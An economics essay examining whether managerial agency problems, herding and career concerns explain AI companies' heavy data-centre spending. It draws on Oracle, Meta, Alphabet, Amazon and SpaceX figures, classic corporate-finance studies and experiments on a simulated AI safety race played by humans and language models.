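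Unused borrowing capacity works much like spare cash, because managers can draw on it without convincing anyone that a particular project is good. In February 2026, analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated that the largest AI builders together held more debt than cash for the first time in this boom, but still carried less debt than the typical large US company. Edwards (2026), in *Big Tech approaches ‘red flag’ moment*, also reported that the share of fund managers who wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets ahead of more capital expenditure had risen from 26 to 35 per cent in a Bank of America survey. That is a sizeable minority, but an executive could fairly say that most owners were not asking for restraint.

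If this is right, the company closest to its borrowing limit should face discipline first, and Oracle has. Its capital expenditure reached 174 per cent of its operating cash flow in the year to May 2026, up from 47 per cent four years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). Oracle has $125 billion of debt (Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*), and the rating agency S&P downgraded the company in July.

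Oracle has since changed how it funds its growth. CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* reported that customers' advance payments covered $11.4 billion of the $28.5 billion Oracle spent between June and August. Most of its new contracts require customers to pay ahead or bring their own chips. In October it said that its capital spending would peak in this financial year and the next, and promised to raise no more than $20 billion of extra financing for AI by mid-2030. On Jensen's theory, these changes would be the result of pressure from outside investors.

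Lenders have begun to distinguish between the richer companies too. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record in October, while the cost for Microsoft's debt remained the lowest among the largest technology companies. Meta still had $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, so higher borrowing costs won't force it to stop its AI spending soon.

Meta's board has also approved a class of non-voting shares, partly to finance AI investment. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Meta (Q3 Results)* pointed out that Meta can sell them without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. The sale would still expose Meta to the investor scrutiny that Jensen thought important, because buyers can refuse the shares or insist on a low price, but once they have bought the shares their only recourse is to sell them.

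Long contracts may weaken discipline in another way. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. A contract to buy computing power or equipment ties up future cash, as debt does, but it forces the company to keep expanding rather than return money to investors.

So the evidence rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which managers spend what they have and stop. The evidence is still consistent with a slower version, in which the need for outside money restrains a company only when its older businesses can no longer guarantee its debts. Oracle has reached that point. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could probably borrow for years before they reach it, so a short race could end before they are restrained.

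### SpaceX and Starlink

SpaceX looks like the clearest case of a company's other businesses subsidising a frontier lab. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, brought in nearly 70 per cent of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). The AI segment, which contains xAI, lost $6.4 billion. The company as a whole lost $4.9 billion, so the rest of it made about $1.5 billion after interest and tax.

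Capital expenditure makes the imbalance much larger. SpaceX spent $20.7 billion on it in 2025, of which AI took about $12.7 billion, or 61 per cent. In the first quarter of 2026 AI took $7.7 billion out of $10.1 billion, or 76 per cent. Adding the AI segment's loss to its capital expenditure for 2025 gives $19.1 billion, more than the whole company's revenue. (The true cash cost was lower, because the loss includes some depreciation on equipment that the segment had already paid for.)

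Starlink can't have paid for all of this spending, and for most of the period it had no obligation to. SpaceX didn't buy xAI until February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the accounts for earlier years include xAI because Elon Musk controlled both companies. The 2025 figures therefore cover two businesses that still had separate shareholders, and xAI was then raising money from investors who had chosen to back an AI lab.

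The merger made people who had invested in rockets and satellites part-owners of a lab that spends several times what it earns, so they now share its costs. Musk, who has most of the votes, decides how much money the lab gets. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion, a drop slightly larger than the AI segment's capital expenditure. SpaceX then sought up to $75 billion from its stock market listing.

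The listing makes it harder to call SpaceX's AI spending empire-building. New shareholders could read about the AI losses before they bought and pay less for their shares, as investors could in Jensen and Meckling's model if they anticipated a founder's behaviour. Earlier SpaceX shareholders had no such warning when they invested. A better test, suggested by Lamont's study of oil companies, is whether AI spending would fall if Starlink had a bad year for reasons unrelated to AI. Starlink has not yet had such a year, and SpaceX has so much new cash that it might not need to cut AI spending if one came.

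Meta provides a small-scale test of Lamont's findings. Its advertising business has for years paid for Reality Labs, a division that makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses and that Meta expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. As Meta's free cash flow disappeared, the company cut its staff by 15 per cent over a year and said it would reduce Reality Labs' losses to about $15 billion in 2027, moving the money mainly to AI. The shortage of cash has made Meta choose between projects, as Lamont's results would suggest, but it has chosen to put more money into AI.

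### Rival explanations

Managers may be spending heavily on AI because they expect high returns. If they are right, managers loyal to shareholders would spend just as much, and the spending involves no agency conflict.

Companies may also be buying options to expand later. Suppose a company pays $2 billion for land and a power connection. There is a 30 per cent chance that demand will boom, in which case the company can add chips and earn $10 billion after paying for them. The site brings in $3 billion on average, so it is worth buying even though seven out of ten such sites will earn nothing. Waiting can also be valuable, especially for chips, because they age quickly and a company can order them once it knows more about demand.

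A company might build early to discourage its rivals. If customers will soon have all the capacity they need, a competitor's next data centre looks like a poor investment. As in the three-lab contest, this works only if the competitors notice and cut back. (Companies may instead copy each other, which is a separate explanation with its own evidence.)

Finally, managers who are loyal to shareholders can still misjudge investments. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) studied chief executives who kept options on their own company's shares long after a cautious person would have exercised them. These executives' wealth and careers already depended heavily on their company, so keeping the options suggested that they overestimated it. Investment at their companies tracked cash flow more closely than at others, particularly where raising more money would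 have required selling shares.

Malmendier and Tate argue that overconfident managers think investors undervalue their shares. These managers spend freely while they have cash, but would rather cut back than sell shares at what they consider a bad price. Jensen's theory also predicts that spending will fall when cash runs out, but it attributes the earlier spending to self-interest rather than an honest mistake.

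Oracle sold $20 billion of shares in a single quarter, and Alphabet also made a large sale. This is evidence against the kind of overconfidence Malmendier and Tate studied, because executives who thought their shares were undervalued would have borrowed more or built less. Executives could still be overconfident about AI if investors are too, since they would then be willing to sell shares at the prices those investors offer.

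Musk's large holding of old SpaceX options is weak evidence of overconfidence under the Malmendier and Tate test. SpaceX was private until 2026, which made its shares hard to sell, and a founder has reasons to keep shares that are unrelated to their price.

The explanations differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Customers' orders | Use of capacity | Write-downs | Share price on news of more spending |
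|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire-building | Lag behind building | Low, or high only at poor prices | Large and late | Falls |
| High expected returns | Keep up with building | High at good prices | Small | Rises |
| Option value | May arrive years later | Low at first | Frequent, on sites that fail | Rises |
| Pre-empting rivals | Move to whoever builds first | Some deliberately spare | Large if rivals build anyway | Rises, while rivals' shares fall |
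| Overconfidence | Fall short of managers' forecasts | Falls short of forecasts | Large, and a surprise to managers | Falls |

### Orders, use and write-downs

Orders have kept up with capital spending so far. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reported a backlog of $677 billion in unfulfilled contracts with business customers, up 73 per cent in a year. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion, and it expects to turn about half of that into sales within three years.

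A good part of these orders comes from AI labs, which makes them less reassuring. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in one quarter, Reuters reported. A lab that is still raising money can pay its cloud bills only if investors stay hopeful. An order from a lab therefore shows that another group of AI executives shares the builder's optimism, which is weaker evidence than an order from a bank or a supermarket that uses AI to save money.

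Capacity use is clearer evidence that high returns, rather than empire-building, explain the spending. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told analysts on a call that customers were using 97.9 per cent of its AI chips. According to *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the call by 龙, every chip contract that expired between June and August was renewed or resold at a price 20 per cent higher than before, although most of the chips were at least four years old. The higher price matters because an empire-builder could also fill a data centre by charging too little. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers took up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. Both executives have an interest in reporting strong demand.

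Amazon's profits also suggest that its spending is paying off, and profits are harder to embellish than remarks on an earnings call. Its cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. That increase is worth about $26 billion over a full year, or about 22 per cent of the $116 billion Amazon spent on capital projects in the twelve months before it, after depreciation. This estimate of the return is rough. It counts spending on warehouses, which makes it too low, and growth from older equipment, which makes it too high. The depreciation also depends on Amazon's own guess about how long chips will last. Still, a return anywhere near this would satisfy most shareholders.

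Microsoft's purchases also fit present demand better than a bet on future growth. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026) reports that about 75 per cent of its capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier and about two thirds in the three quarters between. A company that wanted options on future growth would put more into land, buildings and power, and buy the chips later.

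Meta is harder to judge because it uses most of its capacity itself. When an Oracle data centre is full, customers have chosen to pay for it, whereas Meta's may be full only because its researchers had plenty of experiments to run. Meta has some evidence of a return, as revenue grew by 26 per cent in the third quarter and the company credits AI with part of its advertising growth. But it concedes that its newer AI investments, including the lab that builds its frontier models, will take longer to pay off, and empire-building would be easiest to hide in those investments.

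None of the five companies' third-quarter announcements features a large write-down of AI equipment. (Alphabet's $8.7 billion investment loss was on its shareholdings.) This is weak evidence so far, because companies write equipment down when they no longer expect it to earn back its cost, and big losses would normally appear after demand had disappointed. Old chips that rent for more than they did when new are better evidence that the equipment will earn back its cost, but only while chips stay scarce.

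### Share prices after the results

After the latest results, Alphabet's shares fell by 8 to 11 per cent in after-hours trading and Amazon's fell by 7 per cent. Meta's shares rose by 2 to 6 per cent, Microsoft's by about 3 per cent and Oracle's by 4 to 7 per cent, depending on the time of the report.

These movements don't match the spending plans very well. Meta had just raised the minimum it expected to spend in 2026 by $5 billion, and its shares had gained almost 50 per cent since January, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Amazon kept its plan for the year but gave a cautious sales forecast. Alphabet reported slower advertising growth and a cash shortfall on the same evening. Isolating the effect of capital spending would require many announcements that contained no other news, like those McConnell and Muscarella tried to find for oil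 companies.

Oracle comes closest to a useful experiment. Its capital expenditure was 47 per cent higher than analysts expected, yet its shares rose. Excluding the part customers had prepaid, Oracle spent about $17 billion, below the $19 billion analysts had forecast. Microsoft's shares also rose when it reported free cash flow about $10 billion better than expected, a difference partly due to other companies delivering capacity late. Alphabet's investors had hoped for free cash flow close to zero. Investors seem to object more to the use of shareholders' money than to the data centres themselves, which is roughly the attitude Jensen recommended.

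There is little sign that one company's AI investment deters another's. If Alphabet's investment were taking business away from Amazon, Alphabet's shares should have risen and Amazon's fallen. But Alphabet's shares plunged the day after its results, and Amazon's fell 4.25 per cent the same day, before Amazon had reported its own results, according to Infobae's *Amazon gana un 2,4% menos en el tercer trimestre* (2026). Investors probably took Alphabet's figures as bad news about the returns on AI for everyone.

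Even a clear fall in share prices would not prove that managers were disloyal. If the prize in the two-lab contest doubled, owners who ran their own labs would double their spending, and half of the increase in the prize would go to suppliers. Shareholders could reasonably want the whole industry to spend less but their own company to keep up.

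## Do executives scale up because their rivals do?

A chief executive may want to keep up with rivals even more than the shareholders do. If every large technology company builds data centres that nobody needs, few people will blame any one executive, but an executive who misses a boom that everyone else saw coming is easier to blame. Reputational herding means copying peers despite having information that points the other way, because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. It could make a lab race harder than its owners want even if nobody there enjoys fame or large budgets.

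### Career concerns

The theory grew out of Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982. In his model, a manager's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see the output but not its parts, and even managers don't know their own ability. Employers compete for managers, so they pay each one what they expect him or her to produce. A good year raises the next year's pay because employers attribute part of it to ability. Managers therefore have career concerns, meaning that they care how their present decisions affect others' opinion of their ability.

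Suppose ability and luck vary equally among new managers. Employers then attribute half of any surprise in the first year's output to ability, so a manager who produces an extra $1 million can expect $500,000 more pay the next year. Managers therefore gain by working harder until the effort of producing another $1 million would outweigh the extra $500,000. Employers expect this hard work and allow for it, so it doesn't make managers look more able, but anyone who stopped would look less able than average.

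The pressure weakens as employers learn about a manager's ability. After watching a manager for eight years, they attribute only a tenth of any surprise in the ninth year's performance to ability. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of Holmström's mathematics, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

Career concerns help owners when they make managers work hard. *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017) reviews later research and describes bad incentives as well as good ones. Managers can also protect their reputations through the projects they back, and the safest project for a manager may not be the best one for the owners. A long record in advertising or retail may be weak evidence of a person's judgement of AI, so even experienced executives could still need to show that theirs is good.

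### Why a manager copies the leader

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed how career concerns can lead managers to ignore what they know and imitate each other. In its model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest, each with a private forecast of whether the market will boom or bust. Able managers all receive the same forecast, which is usually right, while the others receive noise. Nobody knows who is able. Boards, future employers and other observers judge each manager's ability from both decisions and the eventual outcome.

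For example, suppose that half of managers are able, and that a boom and a bust are equally likely. The able managers share a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, while the others' forecasts are as random as coin tosses. Observers assume that each manager acts on their own forecast. The table shows what observers would expect to see in 160 pairs of managers.

| Who is able | Both right | Both wrong | Only the follower right | Only the follower wrong |
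|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (40 pairs) | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower only (40 pairs) | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Leader only (40 pairs) | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Neither (40 pairs) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All pairs | 74 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Pairs with an able follower | 48 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Chance that the follower is able | 65% | 46% | 53% | 13% |

A manager's reputation suffers little when both managers are wrong, because able managers make the same mistakes. Two able managers would also have agreed, so any disagreement shows that at least one of the pair is not able, and a manager who is right alone gets little credit. The worst outcome for a manager's reputation is to move second, disagree with the first manager and be wrong.

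Now suppose the leader builds a data centre and the follower's own forecast says not to. The two forecasts deserve equal trust, so a boom and a bust are still equally likely. If the follower copies the leader, they will be right together or wrong together, and the follower's average reputation will be

(64.9 + 46.2)/2 = 55.5 per cent.

If the follower dissents, one of them will be right alone, and the average will be

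(53.3 + 13.3)/2 = 33.3 per cent.

So the follower copies. Observers may eventually realise that followers always copy and stop learning anything from the copying, in which case a copier's reputation stays at 50 per cent whatever happens. Copying is still the safer choice if observers take dissent as a sign of a contrary forecast, because a dissenter can then expect a reputation of only 33.3 per cent.

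### Copying can slow a race too

If the leader had held back and the follower's forecast had favoured building, the same two averages would apply, and the follower would copy the leader's restraint. Herding therefore does not inherently favour building over restraint.

Imitation can cost owners money by leading executives to build either too much or too little. Suppose a data centre would gain $10 billion in a boom and lose $15 billion in a bust. A leader with a favourable forecast thinks a boom is 65 per cent likely, so building is worth an expected $1.25 billion. A follower with the opposite forecast faces even odds and an expected loss of $2.5 billion, but copies the leader and builds anyway. If the gain were instead $15 billion and the loss $10 billion, a leader with an unfavourable forecast would stay out. A follower with a favourable forecast would also stay out, and its owners would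 miss an expected gain of $2.5 billion.

If more companies follow, each new manager is in the same position as the second. The whole industry ends up relying on the leader's forecast, which is wrong 35 per cent of the time.

How observers judge failure can also determine whether the follower builds or holds back. Suppose the leader holds back, but observers think well of bold builders. They leave a lone builder's reputation at 50 per cent after a bust, instead of cutting it to 13. When both companies miss a boom, they rate the managers at 20 per cent instead of 46. The follower then averages 42.4 per cent if it also holds back and 51.7 if it builds alone, so it builds. If observers mocked failed builders and forgave missed booms, the follower would have even more reason to hold back.

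The same reasoning applies to safety tests. An executive who releases a model after two weeks of tests will probably get less blame for an accident if every rival also tests for two weeks. In the contest model, halving the worried managers' expected personal loss was enough to make them spend more than the owners wanted. If blame is high when the rival is cautious and half as high when the rival races, two labs with the same managers could end up both cautious or both racing. If several leading labs called for a slower pace, executives at the others would have a personal reason to join them.

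### Do able managers need to share their mistakes?

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able managers to make correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that correlation is necessary only in the special case where a forecast by itself provides no information about the ability of the person who receives it. The worked example is such a case because a boom and a bust start out equally likely.

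When forecasts are independent, observers can judge the follower without looking at the leader. They rate a follower who is right at 62 per cent and one who is wrong at 29 per cent. If the two forecasts are opposite, the follower's rating averages 45 per cent whether the follower copies or dissents, so there is no reason to copy.

If everyone starts out thinking that a boom is 60 per cent likely, two opposite forecasts cancel out and leave the probability at 60 per cent. A follower then has an average reputation of 48.4 per cent from building and 41.8 per cent from holding back, so building is better for the follower's career whenever the two forecasts disagree, whichever one favoured it. In this version of the model, everyone's initial optimism matters more than the leader's example. This version seems closer to AI, where most technology executives were already optimistic when they made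 their largest commitments.

### Why average managers choose the standard strategy

Jeffrey Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) gives another reason for managers to do what their rivals do. A board can judge a manager more accurately when other companies are doing the same thing, because it can compare their results and allow for any luck they share.

Suppose a board dismisses any chief executive who scores below zero. An executive who follows the industry's usual strategy gets a score equal to their ability, because the board can subtract the luck that firms using that strategy share. An unusual strategy adds half a point on average, but luck also adds or subtracts three points, and the board can't tell this luck from skill.

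- An average manager with an ability of 1 keeps the job for certain under the usual strategy. The unusual one gives a score of 4.5 or −1.5, and so a 50 per cent chance of dismissal.
- A star with an ability of 4 is safe either way, and can choose the better strategy.
- A weak manager with an ability of −1 loses the job under the usual strategy, so gambling on the unusual one can only help.

Most managers therefore avoid a strategy that would be better for the owners, and only the best and worst managers adopt it. In Zwiebel's argument, the average executive makes the standard choice, whether that is to build huge data centres or to rent a little capacity and wait, so the argument does not by itself imply a preference for speed.

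### Learning from rivals

A manager with no interest in reputation might still copy a rival's spending. If a rival with good researchers triples its spending, it may know something the manager doesn't. Economists call this statistical herding: a manager may reasonably give earlier managers' decisions more weight than a single private forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that with two decision-makers the outcome can be efficient, because the follower uses both forecasts. Longer chains can be inefficient, because later managers' decisions stop revealing what they know.

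When executives copy rivals because they learn from them, this is not an agency conflict, since owners who ran the company themselves would do the same. Career concerns can even help, because a manager who wants to look capable will sometimes act on a private forecast that an owner would have ignored.

There is good evidence that managers learn from their rivals' share prices. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues studied falls in share prices that occurred because mutual funds had to sell shares to repay investors who were withdrawing money. These falls contained no news about the companies' prospects, yet other companies in the same line of business cut their investment significantly. The effect was stronger where peers' share prices were normally more informative, and weaker where managers had better information of their own.

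Laurent Frésard, one of the researchers, explained in a 2016 article from the Robert H. Smith School of Business that this encourages common strategies. Investors may not understand a truly new idea well enough to fund it. Even if they do, the company's share price will contain less information than that of a company with a familiar plan. An AI lab that bets on something other than scale would have this problem, because its managers could learn very little about their own strategy from the share prices of Alphabet and Microsoft.

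Learning can still produce a bubble. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) note that new technologies have often led to massive investment and then a severe downturn, which they explain by herding among people with incomplete information. A collapse in AI investment would therefore not show that executives had put their careers first.

### What executives said about investing too little

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts on 23 July 2024 that the risk of under-investing in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. He added that Alphabet could find other uses for the equipment if it bought too much.

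A manager loyal to the owners could argue that building too little is riskier than building too much, but so could a manager who feared being wrong alone. Suppose that surplus capacity would waste $20 billion, while missing a boom would cost the company $100 billion. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of a boom is above one in six. If four companies reason this way about a prize that only one can win, their owners could lose money overall because of competition rather than disloyalty.

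Mark Zuckerberg came closer to describing herd behavior. In a Bloomberg interview the same month, he said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding and might later find they had all spent billions of dollars too much. He still thought they were acting rationally, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little was the greater risk.

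The herding explanation relies on executives being blamed less for a mistake their rivals also made. Zuckerberg probably doesn't need that protection, because he controls Meta's votes and no board or rival employer decides his future. He may still care what investors and researchers think of him, but the reason he gives for scaling up is the size of the potential payoff.

Andy Jassy of Amazon has based his case more on demand. In October 2024 he said AI was perhaps a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, and he often points to how quickly customers take up new capacity. If demand is as strong as he says, Amazon has private information that favours building, so building would not count as reputational herding, which requires a manager to act against such information.

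The executives made all of these remarks in public, to people whose confidence they needed. An executive who was copying rivals to protect a career would be unlikely to tell analysts. The remarks do show that the executives wanted investors to worry about missing a boom. That worry also matters for herding, because it affects how people will judge a company that held back.

### Do the spending plans move together?

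Between 28 January and 5 February 2026, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each announced a large increase in capital spending for the year, and all three later raised the lower end of their plans. The timing is weak evidence that they were responding to each other, because large companies report their results in the same few weeks.

The plans also match much more in direction than in size, with Oracle's spending growing far faster than Microsoft's. This pattern could arise if executives copied their rivals' decisions on whether to build or hold back, or if they shared a belief that AI had become more valuable.

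The contest model helps distinguish matching a rival from wanting the same prize. In that model, loyal managers all spend more when the prize grows, but not simply because a rival has spent more. Detecting herding would require a case where a rival's spending rose while the company's own view of the market stayed the same or got worse. Public accounts don't describe such a case.

A rough alternative is to compare secure managers with insecure ones. If fear for their jobs drove the spending, executives whom a board can dismiss should have expanded faster than founders in control. At Meta, which its founder Mark Zuckerberg controls, capital expenditure grew by 80 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At Amazon, where Andy Jassy is a hired manager, the twelve-month total grew by 82 per cent. These similar growth rates don't support a large effect of career concerns, though two companies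 with different businesses are too few to settle the question.

### Companies that held back

Apple is the best-known exception. It spent under $13 billion on capital projects in the year to September 2025, far less than its large rivals. Its shares fell by nearly a fifth in the first half of 2025, while commentators complained that it had fallen behind in AI. By late October the company was worth $4 trillion. In January 2026 it agreed to use Google's Gemini models in its assistant, Siri.

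Much of the criticism of Apple concerned its delay of Siri features it had already advertised, which would have embarrassed any company. The criticism is therefore only weak evidence that Apple was punished for dissenting before anyone knew the outcome. Apple also had less to gain from building data centres, because it does not rent out computing power as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, and waiting let it see which models worked before it paid for one. These two incentives explain Apple's restraint at least as well as unusual courage does.

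Microsoft slowed or paused some early data-centre projects in 2025. That October its finance chief, Amy Hood, admitted that the company had expected to catch up with demand but had not. This caution lost the company sales, which owners would mind as much as managers would. Microsoft's shares rose after its latest results, which suggests that investors can forgive relative restraint when it comes with plenty of cash.

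Investors have not always favoured expansion. In October 2022, Meta planned to increase capital spending, partly for AI, while much of the industry was cutting costs. Its results were also weak, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. By February 2023 it had reduced the planned spending. Zuckerberg could not lose his job, so reputational herding in the strict sense does not explain the cut well, but pressure to conform at the time favoured spending less.

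### An experiment without careers

For the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. The players had no employer to impress, and each ran an imaginary company against one other player.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the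 players split the prize if they tied.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The rules gave players a strong reason to make an occasional unsafe choice. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. If one made a single unsafe choice, that player would win outright. Even with the maximum chance of a setback set at 90 per cent, one unsafe choice would carry only a 10 per cent chance, and the player could expect 99 points. Yet if both always chose unsafe development, each could expect only 7 points.

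Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first results surprised them.

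Copying seems to have mattered more. In the main analysis, players who had just chosen safe development had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe if their opponent had just made an unsafe choice. But when the researchers used the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall, the estimate was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant.

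The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players had chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe next. This link was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate had the opposite sign.

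Even so, the experiment's players, who had no owners, board or career to consider, chose the unsafe option more than half the time. People can therefore race, and copy a rival, without an agency conflict, since these players had no reputation to protect and already knew the rules and the odds. An executive who cuts tests in response to a rival's launch may be doing what the owners would have done in the same position. The experiment didn't measure how much career concerns would add to that response, and how people play for £2 is a poor guide to how they behave with a company at stake.

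### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the two-player race with seven language models, using 60 players for each model. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the 340 human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
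| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but opponents' previous choices were the best predictor of human decisions and one of the weakest predictors of the model's. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, whereas the humans hardly distinguished between risk levels of 60 and 90 per cent. The human players also varied far more among themselves than most of the models did.

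Pham and colleagues also tested races with three to five companies. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent when leading. When the prompt described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 50 per cent of the time in last place and 63 per cent when leading. This is probably because unsafe choices move a company forward, so reckless players tend to be in front. Without a description, GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84 and 87 per cent in every position.

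The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

The descriptions of executives had the largest effects. Among models given the full range of descriptions, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. Human players' own attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a paid gamble before the race, were almost unrelated to how they played. The models were following an instruction, so their behavior is weak evidence of how much a real chief executive's temperament would matter.

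## When do executives want to go slower than owners?

A chief executive usually has more to lose from a disastrous release than any single shareholder. In the contest model, the worried managers spent less than their owners wanted when the personal loss *R* was large enough. Executives may also be cautious because they have most of their wealth in one company, dislike the upheaval that growth brings, or care more about a lab's mission than its returns.

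### Why shareholders accept gambles that executives refuse

Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they gain little when one company makes itself safer. Managers have no similar way to spread the risk of losing their job or professional reputation. *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* proposed this as a reason companies merge with unrelated businesses. It treated the extra safety as a perk that managers enjoy at shareholders' expense, like the nicer office in Jensen and Meckling's example.

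Suppose a fast release has an equal chance of raising a lab's share price by 60 per cent or cutting it by 40 per cent, while a careful release would leave the price unchanged. The fast release would earn shareholders 10 per cent on average. An index fund with 1 per cent of its money in the lab would see its total wealth rise by 0.6 per cent or fall by 0.4 per cent, so it would favour the fast release.

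The chief executive has $100 million, all of it in the lab's shares, and would mind losing half of it as much as he or she would enjoy doubling it. Someone with this attitude values an even gamble between two amounts at the square root of their product. The fast release would leave the chief executive with $160 million or $60 million, which is worth

√(160 × 60) = 98.

The chief executive therefore prefers the careful release, even though the fast one would bring $110 million on average.

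The same person would accept the gamble if less than five sixths of their money were in the lab. But if failure also meant losing a job and a reputation worth $20 million, they would refuse it however large or small their shareholding.

In the contest model, a larger share always brought managers closer to the owners' choice, because managers judged a gamble only by its average outcome. If managers dislike risk, a larger share can instead make them more cautious than the owners want.

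### What managers did when they became harder to remove

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed business combination laws that made this harder. Unless the board agreed in advance, a buyer had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. The laws gave managers more job security, so economists could study how managers' behavior changed.

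Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used records of US factories from 1976 to 1995. The law that applies to a company depends on the state where it is registered, but its factories are often in other states. They could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. A recession in New York would affect both factories, but the new law would affect only the one owned by the Delaware company.

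Protected companies closed or sold fewer old plants. The chance of losing a plant in a given year fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average of about 9 per cent. They also built or bought fewer new plants, and that rate fell by about 2 points, compared with an average of nearly 7 per cent. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the companies stayed about the same size. Capital spending at existing plants did not change measurably. Factory workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent and office workers' by about 4 per cent, while productivity and profitability fell.

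Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers wanted a quiet life. Closing a plant means laying people off and perhaps fighting a union, and opening one means finding a good project and learning a new business. Managers may also have paid generous wages to avoid conflict with staff.

Empire-builders would have used their new freedom to expand. The only sign of expansion was in head offices and similar sites, where employment rose by roughly a tenth. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that a study of acquisitions had found more empire-building than they did because it oversampled managers who like to expand, while their own results describe the average manager.

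### Acquisitions that make a company safer

Managers can also grow a company because they are cautious. Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, studied the same kind of law and found that protected managers reduced their companies' risk in ways that cost shareholders money. In their 2014 draft, they found that acquisitions in unrelated industries rose by more than a quarter compared with those by unaffected firms in the same state and industry. Managers tended to buy businesses with steady earnings, and the buyers' shares tended to fall when they announced the deals.

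Bertrand and Mullainathan found no increase in diversification, possibly because their main data covered only manufacturing. The two studies disagree about how managers used their freedom, but both suggest that many avoided difficulty or risk.

A cautious acquisition can look like empire-building because both make the company bigger. It can also help a lab race for longer. If Musk's main aim was to keep xAI alive, merging it with SpaceX was cautious for the lab, but not for SpaceX's other shareholders.

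Executives who fear lawsuits do not necessarily make their products safer. Gormley and Matsa, in *Growing out of trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had handled substances that were later found to cause cancer. These companies, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large, cash-rich businesses unrelated to their own. The evidence suggested that managers were mainly protecting themselves. An AI executive worried about liability might likewise build up cash instead of testing models for longer. But the workers had already been exposed, whereas an AI lab can still prevent an accident.

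### Are the founders of AI labs different?

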